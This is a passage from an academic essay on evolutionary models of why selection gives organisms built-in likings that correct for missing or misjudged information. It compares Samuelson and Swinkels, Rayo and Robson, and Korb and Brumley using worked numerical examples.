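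Experiments on people give the weaker claim some support. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely states was the true one. People made too much of weak signals and too little of strong ones. According to the curve that best fits their answers, a signal that should make someone 90% sure leaves her only about 83% sure. One that should make her 51% sure leaves her about 52% sure, so she treats it as roughly twice as strong as it is. The same pattern appears in over five million transactions on a sports betting market, so small stakes in the laboratory are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

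In the version published in 2025, Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way to revise a belief but not exactly how far. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) trace such errors to limited attention and processing capacity. In their model, people first form a simplified picture of their surroundings and then process information imprecisely.

These people are still far from having a single rule. The fitted curve has an exponent of 0.76, where 1 would mean that perceived strength rose in proportion to true strength and 0 would mean that people treated all signals as equally strong. But people in experiments of this type are normally told how reliable each signal is, while a forager has to find that out for herself. Augenblick and colleagues also cite 2005 work by Cade Massey and George Wu, who found that people pay too much attention to the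 signal itself and too little to the environment that produces it. The forager in the model makes a very similar error when she notices that there have been many good seasons but doesn't ask whether good seasons are any guide to the danger of famine.

Research on animal learning is harder to reconcile with a single rule for revising beliefs. The review *Origins of Knowledge* describes the classic finding, by John Garcia and Robert Koelling among others, that rats easily connect a taste with later sickness, and sights and sounds with an electric shock, but are much slower to connect a taste with a shock, or sights and sounds with sickness. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats how fast animals learn an association, and how long they remember it, as traits that selection can adjust to local conditions. On this view, selection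 could make an animal revise some beliefs quickly and others slowly, which Samuelson and Swinkels' agent cannot do.

Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens produced such a change in the laboratory by keeping populations of fruit flies for dozens of generations in conditions where either colour or odour was the more reliable guide to an unpleasant taste. Dunlap's university reported that some populations evolved to learn about odour better than colour, and others the reverse, as a simple model had predicted (UMSL, 2014). So selection can quickly make animals better at learning from the type of signal that has been more reliable. This counts against the single rule and weakens the claim that selection can easily adjust tastes but not ways of forming beliefs.

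However, the flies' adjustment was very broad, between just two of their senses. Selection would have a much harder time fitting a separate rule to each food, season and predator. The flies also came to learn differently only about how to avoid a taste they already disliked. Without that dislike, better learning about colours and odours would not have helped them in this experiment. The results suggest that animals have more than one belief rule and that likings therefore have less to correct than the model implies, though probably still a good deal.

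Korb and Brumley are willing to grant that estimates rise smoothly with signals, but they object strongly that the agent responds only to what she perceives at the moment. They call it absurd to suppose that evolution would make no use of memory. This is partly a matter of interpretation. The model allows a signal to summarise what the agent remembers, and one of Samuelson and Swinkels' own examples concerns someone who has not seen a famine for a long time. But the agent cannot use her memory to improve the rule itself, because she makes only one decision and so can never compare her earlier estimates with what happened afterwards.

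This omission is serious for some signals. An animal that often gets a stomach ache after eating something with a certain smell can learn how well the smell predicts illness, and the more it learns, the less it needs an inborn aversion. Korb and Brumley's simulation also leaves out memory, so it can't show how much difference learning would make.

Memory helps far less with the danger in the forager's example, because failure there means dying before she can reproduce. If she remembers refusing food ten times, she must have survived all ten refusals. From her own experience, she would conclude that going hungry is perfectly safe, when the true chance of surviving it is one in three.

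## How can a preference carry information that the agent never receives?

The agent in Rayo and Robson's model reasons correctly but never sees one of the facts that matter, whereas Samuelson and Swinkels' forager has the evidence and misreads it. Her ancestors in Rayo and Robson's model lived with that unseen fact for thousands of generations, so selection could fit her tastes to it. Rayo and Robson set out the model in a November 2012 draft marked preliminary. By April 2014, they were also arguing that an agent's ignorance determines how strongly she likes something.

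### Two clues to a hidden state

Suppose a woman is deciding how many hours a week to spend in the sun. Let *x* be the number she chooses and σ be the hidden state of the world, which here is the number that would be best for her this year. F(*x*, σ) is the number of surviving offspring she can expect if she chooses *x* and the state is σ.

Two kinds of information are relevant to σ. The ancestral information, *s*, consists of facts that have been stable over many generations, such as how much sunlight people generally need to make enough vitamin D. The agent never observes *s*. The local information, *t*, is what she can see, such as how quickly her skin reddens this summer. It changes too fast for natural selection to adapt her preferences to it.

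In the model, selection first gives the agent a utility function that suits the clue *s*. She then observes a second clue, *t*, and picks the action with the highest expected utility, using the correct probability of each state given *t* alone. Finally, the state takes effect and influences how many offspring she has. The action that maximises expected offspring given both clues is *x*\*(*s*, *t*), and Rayo and Robson call a utility function optimal if it leads her to that action for every combination of *s* and *t*. They assume that selection has had time to find an optimal one, and don't model mutation and inheritance.

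One of their examples of ancestral information, the link between a partner's smell and the compatibility of his immune system, now looks doubtful. *Female-mediated selective sperm activation may remodel major histocompatibility complex-based mate choice decisions* found that women preferred the smell of men with similar immune genes, and it describes the earlier evidence as contradictory. Biologists often assume the opposite preference, because children of parents with different immune genes may be healthier. The model doesn't depend on this example, and vitamin D illustrates it equally well.

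### Four possible arrangements

Rayo and Robson compare four arrangements, which differ in whether the individual knows *s* and in whether her utility function can change with *t*.

| | Her likings can change with *t* | Her likings cannot change with *t* |
|---|---|---|
| She knows *s* | I. Offspring-only utility is enough | II. Offspring-only utility is enough |
| She does not know *s* | III. An inborn command for each value of *t* is enough | IV. Fixed likings have to make up for what she doesn't know |

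If she knows *s*, she is the familiar fully informed agent, a case that Rayo and Robson set aside as unrealistic.

If her likings can change with *t*, selection can bypass her judgement by giving her a utility of 1 for choosing *x*\*(*s*, *t*) and 0 for anything else. When her skin reddens at the rate that makes nine hours best, she wants exactly nine hours. Rayo and Robson call this creature an automaton. She needs no beliefs about what sunlight does, because her likings already favour the best choice.

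People respond to temperature a little like an automaton. A cold drink gives more pleasure to someone who is too hot than to someone who is too cold. Cabanac coined the word "alliesthesia" for the way a stimulus can please or displease depending on the body's state. *Effect of time-of-day on human dynamic thermal perception* reports such pleasure when a local discomfort suddenly stopped, even while people's surroundings were changing. But temperature is an easy case, because the body can measure it and the right response hardly varies. In other cases an automaton can fail, as any fixed routine can, because animals keep meeting situations that none of their ancestors met. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* lists this novelty among the main reasons why animals care about anything other than fitness.

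In the remaining arrangement, she doesn't know *s* and her likings don't change with *t*. Rayo and Robson think this is the closest to human beings, though they admit that it is a simplification and that humans may have ended up with it by "phylogenetic happenstance", an accident of evolutionary history. All four arrangements lead to the same choices, so selection cannot favour one over another based on those choices alone. The theorem therefore shows that fixed likings can make up for missing knowledge, but not that nothing else could. To explain why they evolved, we also need to know what each arrangement would require of a brain, which the model leaves out.

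### Moving a fact from beliefs into tastes

A fixed liking can replace a fact that an organism doesn't know, even though the fact should affect the organism differently depending on what it sees. For example, a pregnant woman can eat either a bitter leaf or her usual roots. With the roots she can expect 1.4 surviving children. With the leaf she can expect 2.0 if it contains a certain nutrient and 1.0 if it doesn't.

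Three in four leaves with this taste contain the nutrient, but she doesn't know this and starts from even odds. Plants with the nutrient are lush three times as often as plants without it, and plants without it are stunted three times as often as plants with it. She can see how the plant has grown, so she puts the chance of the nutrient at 75% if the plant is lush and 25% if it is stunted. Someone who also knew the ancestral three-in-four rate would put the chances at 90% and 50%.

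If the plant is stunted, she expects 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 1.0 = 1.25 children from eating the leaf, so she eats the roots. The better-informed person expects 1.5 children from eating the leaf, so she eats it.

Suppose the woman's beliefs stay the same, but she now values the leaf at 2.1 if it has the nutrient and 1.3 if it doesn't. Her expected utility is then 0.25 × 2.1 + 0.75 × 1.3 = 1.5 for a stunted plant and 0.75 × 2.1 + 0.25 × 1.3 = 1.9 for a lush one. These are the numbers of children that the better-informed person expects, so she now eats the leaf when she should, even though her estimates of the nutrient are no better.

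In general, this method requires a utility function U that satisfies

Σ U(*x*, σ, *s*) P(σ | *t*) = Σ F(*x*, σ) P(σ | *s*, *t*)

for every action and every value of *t*, where the sums run over the possible states. The left-hand side is the utility she expects from what she sees, and the right-hand side is the number of offspring that someone with both clues would expect. Rayo and Robson show that when there are as many possible local signals as states, such a function almost always exists and is unique. With fewer signals than states, there are usually many. When σ and *t* can take any value on a continuous scale, existence is a delicate question.

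Selection acts on what she does, so her expected utility need not equal the informed person's expected offspring. It only has to be highest for the same action, and this weaker requirement avoids most of the difficulty. In the example, she would make the right choice with any flat liking for the leaf greater than 0.15, whether or not the leaf had the nutrient.

### The theorem

For continuous choices, Rayo and Robson prove that offspring plus one further term is enough:

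U = F(*x*, σ) + L(*x*, *s*).

L is a built-in liking that depends on her action and the ancestral information, but not on *t* or the hidden state. If her utility has this form, with the right L, the action that maximises her expected utility given *t* alone is *x*\*(*s*, *t*), the best action given both clues.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- A higher *s* or a higher *t* makes high values of σ more likely, and the probabilities change smoothly.
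- Each action has diminishing returns, so there is a single best choice.
- A higher σ increases the gain from doing a little more of any action.
- If she chooses several actions at once, doing more of one never reduces the gain from doing more of another.

In the sunlight example, any sign that she needs more sun is therefore a reason to spend more time in it. The assumptions would fail for a sign that pointed to more sun at low values and less at high ones.

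To construct L, take any number of hours *x* and ask what local signal would make it the best choice, given *s*. Call that signal *t*(*x*, *s*). Write F′(*x*, σ) for the rate at which offspring rise with *x*. Then

L(*x*, *s*) = −∫₀ˣ E[F′(*z*, σ) | *t*(*z*, *s*)] d*z*.

Whichever choice is right, she would mistakenly see a gain or loss in going further. The slope of L at that choice cancels this gain or loss.

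To check that this works, look at how her expected utility changes as she increases *x*. The rate of change is

E[F′(*x*, σ) | *t*] − E[F′(*x*, σ) | *t*(*x*, *s*)].

When *x* is the best choice, *t*(*x*, *s*) equals the signal *t* she has seen, so the two terms cancel. When *x* is below the best choice, *t*(*x*, *s*) is lower than *t*. A lower signal goes with lower values of σ, and so with a smaller gain from increasing *x*. The subtracted term is therefore the smaller one, and her expected utility rises with *x*. When *x* is above the best choice, the reverse holds and her expected utility falls as *x* increases. Her expected utility therefore has a single peak, at *x*\*(*s*, *t*).

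With several actions, L is a sum of terms like this one, each depending on a single action. The proof is longer and requires that the actions don't interfere with each other.

### Ten hours or five

Rayo and Robson's main example makes the liking easy to calculate. Suppose her expected number of offspring falls with the square of the distance between the hours she chooses, *x*, and the best number, σ, so that F = −(*x* − σ)² plus a constant. Both clues are right on average but have independent errors, with variance 1 for *s* and 4 for *t*. Before she sees anything, she has no idea what σ might be.

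The precision of a clue is one divided by its variance. The share of the total precision that belongs to *s* is

λ = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8,

so someone with both clues would choose 0.8*s* + 0.2*t*. The theorem gives a liking of

L = −[λ/(1 − λ)] (*x* − *s*)² = −4(*x* − *s*)².

Suppose *s* is 10 and *t* is 5. If she cared only about offspring, she would choose five hours, since that is her best estimate of σ. If she also has the liking, she maximises −(*x* − 5)² − 4(*x* − 10)² and chooses nine. Someone who knew both numbers would also choose nine, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

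By her own estimate, nine hours is a bad choice, with an expected squared error of 20, compared with only 4 for five hours. Someone with both clues would estimate 0.8 for nine hours and 16.8 for five. So she chooses nine hours for the sake of being in the sun, even though she expects fewer offspring as a result, and ends up with more than if she had followed her estimate.

Averaged over many occasions, the squared error falls from 4 with offspring-only utility to 0.8. An automaton that ignored *t* and always chose *s* hours would average 1, so her own observations still help, although they change her choice only a little. If the estimate from her skin were six hours instead of five, she would choose 9.2 instead of 9. Rayo and Robson call this responsiveness, relative to that of an agent who cares only about offspring, her "autonomy". Here it is 1 − λ, or 0.2.

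Selection could reach this liking by small steps, which Rayo and Robson assume but do not show. If the liking is −*k*(*x* − *s*)², where *k* is its strength, her average squared error is (4 + *k*²)/(1 + *k*)². The error is 4 when *k* is 0, about 3.3 when *k* is 0.1 and 1.25 when *k* is 1. It keeps falling until it reaches its minimum of 0.8 when *k* is 4, so at every strength below 4 a slightly stronger liking does better. Above 4, the error climbs slowly towards 1 as the liking grows so strong that she ignores what she sees.

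The calculation also assumes that she doesn't treat her own tastes as evidence. If she noticed that she liked ten hours best and worked out why, she would know *s* and correctly estimate σ at 9. But she would still have the liking, so she would maximise −(*x* − 9)² − 4(*x* − 10)² and choose 9.8. Counting the ancestral information twice in this way would raise her average squared error from 0.8 to about 0.93. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the same assumption by arguing that our ancestors were unlikely to have thought systematically about what they could learn from their emotions. The assumption seems safe for most animals and less safe for people, but the damage from breaking it in this example is small compared with the benefit of having the liking.

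### How hard work feels

Rayo and Robson apply the same method to work. Let *x* be effort, σ the return on each unit of effort, and *c*(*x*) the true cost of the effort in offspring, so that F = σ*x* − *c*(*x*). If *s* and *t* are both estimates of the return, an optimal utility function is

U = σ*x* − *c*(*x*)/(1 − λ) + λ*sx*/(1 − λ).

The cost of effort is now divided by 1 − λ, which makes it larger than the true cost. The final term represents a liking for the work itself.

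Suppose that *c*(*x*) is *x*²/2, that λ is one half, and that local signs put the return at 4 per unit. If she cared only about offspring, she would work until the next bit of effort cost as much as she expected it to earn, stopping at 4 units. If the ancestral estimate for this kind of work is 6, the best estimate from both clues is 5, so she should put in 5 units. Her utility function leads her to do this because effort at that point really costs 5 per unit but, once her liking for the work is subtracted from the exaggerated cost, feels as if it costs 4, the return she expects. If the ancestral estimate were 2, she should stop at 3 units, where effort really costs 3 per unit but still feels as if it costs 4.

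So work feels easier than it is when it has generally brought more benefit than it now seems to, and harder when it has brought less. Rayo and Robson think it plausible that a ten-kilometre walk feels like less effort with a magnificent view than on the way to work. The model could account for this if walks with wide views had generally benefited our ancestors, perhaps because they could see game or water from far away. But that is a guess about *s*, and one could make a similar guess about almost any pleasant activity.

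### Does she want offspring as well as sunshine?

The theorem describes a person who wants offspring, also likes certain actions, and will give up some of one for the other. But offspring depend on the action and the hidden state, so, as Rayo and Robson point out, the same utility function could be written in terms of those two without mentioning offspring. The theorem therefore shouldn't be read as a prediction about what people feel.

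The sunlight example shows how far this can go. A woman with the utility function

−(*x* − 0.8*s* − 0.2σ)²

wants her hours in the sun to be close to a target, which depends partly on a fixed number and partly on the state of the world. She has no separate wish for descendants. Yet whatever she sees, she makes the same choice as the woman who maximises −(*x* − σ)² − 4(*x* − *s*)², because the two functions rank every choice in the same way. The same is true of work. One can describe the worker as exaggerating the cost of effort and liking the work, or simply as finding the effort more or less costly than it is.

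This freedom helps the theory because a model that required an explicit wish for offspring could not apply to animals that have no idea of descendants. In the second version, σ could be something an animal can perceive signs of, such as the strength of the sun. But the freedom also means that nobody can use the theorem to work out how much people should care about children compared with food or comfort, since the answer depends on how one chooses to write the function.

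Some conclusions don't depend on this choice. Offspring-only utility is almost never optimal for an individual who doesn't know *s*. Given any signal *t*, it leads to the right action for at most one value of *s*, which in the sunlight example is the value equal to *t*. Her autonomy is also the same however one writes the function. So is the extent to which her best choice departs from what she believes is best for her offspring. At nine hours, she believes that she is losing offspring at a rate of 8 for each further hour. (The general formula is 2λ(*t* − *s*); the 2012 draft leaves out the 2.)

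### Why one agent reaches the optimum and the other does not

Even with the best liking, Samuelson and Swinkels' forager had a 0.525 chance of success, compared with 0.556 for someone with full knowledge. The woman in the sun does as well as anyone could with the two clues. Correct reasoning is not quite what makes the difference, although she does reason better and Rayo and Robson describe the difference as one of informational structure.

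Her beliefs are correct only given how little she knows. If *s* stays at 10 for thousands of generations, the best number of hours when she sees a *t* of 5 is 9 on average, but she always says 5. Someone watching her there would conclude that she badly underestimated the value of sunlight, just as the forager misjudges the danger of going hungry.

The proof requires only that a higher *t* raise her estimate of σ, so her beliefs don't need to be correct either. Suppose she overreacts to the state of her skin and believes the best number of hours is twice what it really suggests. A liking of strength 9 with its peak at about 8.9 hours would then correct for both the overreaction and the missing fact. She would make the same choices as before, 9 hours when *t* is 5 (believing 10 was best) and 9.2 hours when *t* is 6 (believing 12 was best).

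A liking cannot completely correct her if she gives several local clues the wrong relative weights. Suppose she averages what her skin suggests with a worthless omen. Her errors will then vary with the omen, and a constant liking for sunlight cannot offset them all. The forager's worthless signal about the danger of going hungry causes the same problem. If she ignored that signal and always believed that her chance of surviving without food was 0.6, when it is really 1/3, she would be just as ignorant. But a liking for food of about 0.27 would then lead her to eat whenever she should, giving her the full 0.556 chance of success.

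Selection can cancel the agent's error with a suitable liking if the error changes consistently with what the agent sees. If the error varies with things that have no bearing on the best choice, a liking can reduce the damage but not remove it. Real animals presumably make both sorts of error.

Rayo and Robson's model shows that built-in likings would be useful even to an animal that made no mistakes in reasoning, which Samuelson and Swinkels' simpler model cannot show. Korb and Brumley dismiss Rayo and Robson's model in a footnote as interesting but unnecessarily complex, and say it leaves Samuelson and Swinkels' main propositions unquestioned. They are right that the two models don't contradict each other, but the extra mathematics is needed to establish the additional result.

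The models also differ in what they predict about people living as their ancestors did. Rayo and Robson conclude that the right likings would have produced optimal choices in hunter-gatherer societies, and they place the systematic biases in modern times in the abstract of their 2014 revision. Samuelson and Swinkels' forager, however, was biased from the start. If hunter-gatherers in familiar surroundings regularly ate when the danger was too great, that would be evidence for her kind of ignorance.

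## Is a liking's strength set by the good's value or by the agent's ignorance?

Rayo and Robson reject what they describe as a common view, that people like best whatever did most for their ancestors' reproduction. On this view, a food that added twice as much to fitness would be twice as enjoyable.

Rayo and Robson gradually rejected the common view that a liking's strength reflects the good's value. Their 2012 draft held that the marginal utility of an action reflects both its contribution to fitness and the ancestral information. In April 2013, they called the common view "incomplete" because the best liking for a good depends on both the good's significance and the agent's ignorance of that significance. A year later, they called it "inaccurate" and mentioned only the ignorance. Under the 2013 wording, a more valuable good should still be liked more, other things being equal, but the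 later wording leaves it unclear whether value matters at all.

Kozuch (2018), in *No Pain, No Gain (in Darwinian Fitness)*, defends a version of the common view, arguing that selection brings feelings into line with the average fitness effect of each type of event. Feelings motivate a creature to repeat or avoid the kinds of event that cause them, so a creature leaves more offspring if its feelings match the usual effects of those events on fitness. This would explain why being left out of a group hurts without damaging the body, and why orgasm gives intense pleasure without being exceptionally good for one's health. Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, expects some correlation between what organisms prefer and what raises their fitness, but not an equally strong one in every domain. In a cultural species like ours,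 a taste for whatever is popular can spread even if it lowers fitness.

Kozuch's examples fit the rival view too. Someone hurt by exclusion may have no idea how it affects her chances of having children. To separate the two views, we need things that matter equally for reproduction, but that people understand some better than others. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest courtship as an example. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate liking for courtship, however much courtship matters for reproduction.

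### Poor information and strong urges

Samuelson and Swinkels' first example shows how ignorance can make the best liking stronger. As before, δ is the agent's estimate of how much accepting an option would raise her chance of success, and Δ is the true figure. Suppose that the average true figure rises in a straight line with her estimate:

E{Δ | δ = *t*} = *a* + *bt*.

Here *a* is the average advantage of accepting when she thinks the two choices are equally good, and *b* measures how informative her estimates are. Accurate estimates would give *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. If *b* is close to zero, her estimate says almost nothing about the truth. The best liking makes her indifferent where the two choices really are equally good on average, so

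*y* = *a*/*b*.

Suppose *a* is 0.1. If *b* is 0.5, the best liking is 0.2, and she eats unless she thinks that eating lowers her chance of survival by more than 0.2. If *b* is only 0.1, the best liking is 1, and she eats no matter what she believes. She is right to do so, because even when she is certain that eating will kill her and that not eating will save her, eating is on average as good as not eating.

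She may need this push even if she already overrates the food. Suppose *b* is 0.5 and her estimates of the advantage of eating average 0.4. The true advantage then averages 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3, so she overrates eating by 0.1 on average. When her estimate is high, this does no harm, because she eats and is right to. Her mistakes come when she thinks eating is slightly worse than going without, so she needs a liking rather than an aversion. If she puts the advantage at −0.1, for example, it is really 0.05 on average, and without a liking she would wrongly refuse.

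We can rewrite the formula to show what value and ignorance each contribute. Let V be the average true advantage of the option and M her average estimate of it. Then *a* = V − *b*M, and so

*y* = V/*b* − M.

In the example, the best liking is 0.3/0.5 − 0.4 = 0.2. The best liking is stronger when the option is more valuable, and value counts for more when her estimates are less informative. If the option is harmful on average, less informative estimates make the best aversion stronger instead. The best liking equals her average error, V − M, only when *b* is 1 or V is zero.

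Samuelson and Swinkels accept that both the good's value and the agent's ignorance strengthen a liking. They expect options of high value to have high utility, and find it unsurprising that people have powerful urges to flee dangerous animals and eat certain foods. They illustrate the effect of poor information with blinking. People can partly control blinking, but they can't put it off for more than a few seconds, and they are unlikely ever to have reliable evidence that they should put it off longer. The urge to cough after swallowing water the wrong way at a dinner party is similar.

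These examples are suggestive, but they don't clearly distinguish the two views. Choking can kill, so the common view also predicts a strong urge to cough. Blinking is a better case, since missing one blink does little harm, but both the harm and the urge grow as the eye dries. Much blinking is also a reflex, which doesn't require weighing utilities.

In an anecdote about hiking across Baffin Island, Rayo and Robson say that hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers pose the greater total danger because there are so many to cross. They explain this by relative precision. Ancestral information about large carnivores is precise compared with anything the hiker can observe, whereas she often has good local reasons to cross a river. But an aversion affects one encounter at a time, and they say that a river is less dangerous per encounter, so the common view also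 predicts the greater fear of bears. A better example would compare two things that are equally dangerous per encounter.

### Right on average, wrong at the margin

An agent can need an aversion even if she is right on average about both of her choices. In Samuelson and Swinkels' third example, her chance of success if she rejects the option, *q*, is always 1/4. Her signal about *q* is useless, and is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1/2. She observes exactly her chance of success if she accepts, *p*, which is usually low but occasionally high, with a probability density of −ln *p* between 0 and 1. She takes both signals at face value. Both average 1/4, so neither belief is biased.

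The option might be raiding a bees' nest for honey, if most nests are dangerous and a few are fairly safe. Her signal about going without honey never exceeds 1/2, so she never sees a tie when the nest is one of the safest. Over the occasions when she does see a tie, the average of *p* is

∫₀^½ *p*(−ln *p*) d*p* / ∫₀^½ (−ln *p*) d*p* ≈ 0.149/0.847 ≈ 0.176.

Subtracting the true value of *q* gives about −0.07. (Omitting the division, as Samuelson and Swinkels do in their footnote, gives −0.10, which is also negative.) Accepting is therefore the worse choice on average when she is indifferent, and she does best with an aversion of about 0.06. This aversion raises her chance of success only from about 0.324 to 0.327, so selection for it would be weak.

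Samuelson and Swinkels later compare this case with one in which *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1/2, and nothing else changes. When she sees a tie, *p* now averages exactly 1/4, so she needs neither a liking nor an aversion. Yet her information about *p* is less valuable here. Someone who also knew *q* could use that information to raise her chance of success by 0.0625 over always rejecting, compared with about 0.090 in the first case. The agent therefore needs a stronger push in the first case, where her information is better, the reverse of the usual pattern. The strength of a liking depends on how wrong she is when she is close to indifferent, and neither value nor ignorance alone determines it.

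### Does a gap in prediction make liking unrelated to fitness?

Korb and Brumley accept that likings fill gaps in prediction (their Gap Theory), but they object to what they call the Non-Association Thesis, the claim that how much organisms like an action is unrelated to its effect on their fitness. They attribute this claim to both pairs of economists and argue that it doesn't follow from Gap Theory. If likings correct errors, they will be unrelated to fitness only if the errors are too. Psychologists have found many systematic errors in human prediction, so nobody can assume that the errors are unrelated to fitness.

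The objection is logically sound, but it partly misdescribes the view it criticizes. Samuelson and Swinkels explicitly say that valuable options tend to have high utility. The objection fits Rayo and Robson's 2014 wording better. Even there, though, the relevant ignorance is about a good's significance, and an agent can't underestimate the significance of a good that has none.

Korb and Brumley also argue that the association between liking and fitness should be positive. They say that animals that enjoyed harmful actions died out before prediction evolved, and that prediction could never have undone the association. The claim about prediction seems too strong, because if prediction became accurate, there would be no gap left to fill, and Gap Theory itself implies that the optimal strength of a liking would fall to zero.

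Korb and Brumley tested their argument with a simulation on a grid of 41 by 41 cells, starting with 40 agents. Each agent inherits a liking *y* for an action and estimates of its chances of reproducing with and without the action. It decides by the same rule as Samuelson and Swinkels' agent. An agent that succeeds in reproducing places one offspring in a randomly chosen neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. Offspring inherit the parent's traits, with small random mutations in the traits allowed to evolve. Korb and Brumley ran each setting 30 times, for 501 steps a run, and replaced any run in which the population died out.

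In the first experiment, only likings evolved. Korb and Brumley measured the correlation between an agent's liking for the action and its number of offspring. The correlation was about −0.013 when the true chances of success were 0.15 with the action and 0.20 without it, and the agents put the chance with the action at 0.16. It was about zero when both chances were 0.20 and the agents knew this. It was about +0.012 when the true chances were 0.20 with the action and 0.15 without it, and the agents put them at 0.19 and 0.14. Korb and Brumley conclude that the correlation is negative when agents overrate an action and positive when they underrate it.

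The third setting doesn't support this explanation. The agents underrate both chances by 0.01, so they still judge the difference correctly, at 0.05, and their estimate of it has no error for a liking to correct. A simpler explanation fits all three results. Agents that like the action more are more likely to take it, so they have more offspring if it is the better choice and fewer if it is the worse one. The correlations are also tiny, accounting for less than 0.02% of the variation. Korb and Brumley found that they were larger early in the runs and shrank as the population became more uniform.

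The correlations compare individuals who differ in how much they like one action. The common view is about whether people like more valuable goods more than less valuable ones. A test of that view would have to give the agents several goods of different value and compare the likings that evolved.

In the second experiment, Korb and Brumley varied when likings and predictions began to evolve. The table shows the average liking at the end, depending on whether agents initially underrated the action, judged it accurately or overrated it.

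| What evolved | Underrated | Accurate | Overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likings only | 0.876 | 0.737 | 0.721 |
| Likings from the start, predictions from step 150 | 0.838 | 0.735 | 0.660 |
| Both from the start | 0.630 | 0.583 | 0.524 |
| Predictions from the start, likings from step 150 | 0.402 | 0.379 | 0.363 |
| Neither | 0.231 | 0.186 | 0.138 |

Agents that underrated the action came to like it more, as Gap Theory suggests. The figures were also higher in runs where likings evolved first, which Korb and Brumley take as support for their account of how feelings and prediction evolved. But the likings in those runs had 150 more steps to grow than those that started late.

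Agents whose predictions were accurate and stayed accurate evolved a liking of 0.737. This is awkward because they had no prediction error for a liking to correct, so their best liking should have been zero. Agents that overrated the action averaged 0.721, when they should, if anything, have evolved an aversion.

The likely reason is that the true chances of success never change within a run. In Samuelson and Swinkels' model these chances vary from one occasion to the next, so a liking that is too strong makes the agent accept when she should refuse. They remark in a footnote that the problem would be trivial if the chances were fixed, because selection would only have to reward the right action or penalise the wrong one. Suppose the chances are always 0.2 with the action and 0.1 without it, and an agent knows this. She takes the action every time, whether her liking is 0, 0.7 or 5. Selection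 removes only agents with an aversion of 0.1 or more, and mutation can raise likings without lowering fitness. The figures in the table therefore partly reflect how far likings happened to drift, and can't show how strong a liking should be.

### How value and ignorance combine

Korb and Brumley also suggest how errors could produce a positive association. Organisms might be too cautious, underrating both the benefits of good actions and the harm of bad ones. Likings would then compensate for the underrated benefits, and aversions for the underrated harm.

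However, a cautious agent needs a liking only if her caution comes from not knowing which kinds of thing are usually good. An agent who thinks that every benefit and every harm is half its true size can still tell benefits from harms, so she accepts whenever she should, and her best liking is zero.

Suppose a forager's observations are so unreliable that the best estimate of an option's advantage is halfway between what she observes and the average for options of that kind. She doesn't know the averages and treats them all as zero, so her own estimate is simply half of what she observes. She is then too low by half the average for that kind of option, on marginal occasions as on all others, and a liking of that size corrects her exactly. A food that raises her chance of survival by 0.3 on average calls for a liking of 0.15, and one that raises it by 0.1 calls for a liking of 0.05. Something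 that lowers it by 0.3 calls for an aversion of 0.15. If her observations were better and deserved 80% of the weight, the best liking for the first food would be only 0.06. In general,

*y* = (1 − *k*)V,

where *k* is the weight that her observations deserve and V is the average advantage of that kind of option.

Among goods she judges equally badly, the best liking is proportional to value, as the common view holds. Of two equally valuable goods, she should more strongly like the one she judges less accurately. If she learns nothing from her observations, *k* is zero and her likings should match the goods' average values, so Kozuch's claim would be exactly right for her.

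The common view also holds for Robson and Robalino's forager, whose best utility function is the fitness function itself. In the year when she gets roots at a rate of 0.45 and meat at a rate of 0.05, a little more meat would raise her number of offspring by three times as much as the same amount of extra roots, so she wants it three times as much.

Value also matters in the sunlight example. Suppose that spending the wrong number of hours in the sun reduced the woman's offspring by three times as much. She would be no more ignorant, because the two clues would be just as precise, but Rayo and Robson's formula would give a liking of −12(*x* − *s*)² instead of −4(*x* − *s*)², which is three times as strong when measured in offspring. Their 2013 wording, in which both significance and ignorance matter, therefore fits the mathematics of their 2012 draft better than the 2014 wording does.

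So the common view is wrong as a general rule, though likings are still related to fitness. A liking makes up for the part of a good's value that the agent misses when she is close to indifferent. That part was probably large for food and sex, because our distant ancestors can hardly have understood their effects on reproduction, so the strength of these likings may be a fair guide to the goods' past value. It is a much worse guide for activities such as courtship, which people can value for their known results.

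## Why can temptation and fear run against what the agent believes?

If people judge the same good well in some circumstances and badly in others, no single strength of liking for it can be right in all of them. Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of a steak, where the agent sometimes has to decide whether to go hunting for it and sometimes only whether to eat one already in front of her.

They suspect that our ancestors were better at judging whether to hunt than whether to eat, since recent experience was a better guide to herds than to famine. A hunter who thought a trip too dangerous was often right, but one who thought food plentiful enough to leave a steak uneaten was often wrong. A strong liking for steak would make a hunter go on hunts she should refuse, while a weak one would make her too ready to leave steaks uneaten.

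Selection could adjust a hunter's choices by adding a dislike of exertion or a fear of predators. But Samuelson and Swinkels doubt it could do this for every kind of hunt, because what people have to do to get food changes too quickly.

### A penalty for refusing what is there

In their model of the two decisions, eating the steak gives the agent the same utility *y* either way. But the sight and smell of a steak are reliable enough for selection to attach a further utility, *z*, to leaving it uneaten when it is there. Someone who decides not to hunt sees no steak, so *z* doesn't affect her. As before, δ is the agent's estimate of how much accepting would raise her chance of success. She therefore

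- goes hunting when *y* + δ > 0;
- eats a steak that is in front of her when *y* − *z* + δ > 0.

If *z* is negative, refusing the steak feels bad. This strengthens the push to eat it without strengthening the push to hunt.

Economists call this choice-set dependence, because the utility of an option depends on which other options are available. For example, someone might enjoy vegetables less when there are chips on the table. Switching from vegetables to chips when chips become available isn't enough to show choice-set dependence, since she may like each of them the same amount as before.

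Proposition 2 gives the condition under which the agent can do without *z*. Δ is again the true effect of accepting on her chance of success. The best *z* is zero if and only if there is a single estimate *t*\* for which

E{Δ | δ = *t*\*, steak to be hunted} = E{Δ | δ = *t*\*, steak at hand} = 0.

One liking could correct both errors only if, at that estimate, accepting and refusing were equally good on average for both hunts and meals. This would be a coincidence if she judges the two by different evidence.

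### A stronger push for the steak at hand

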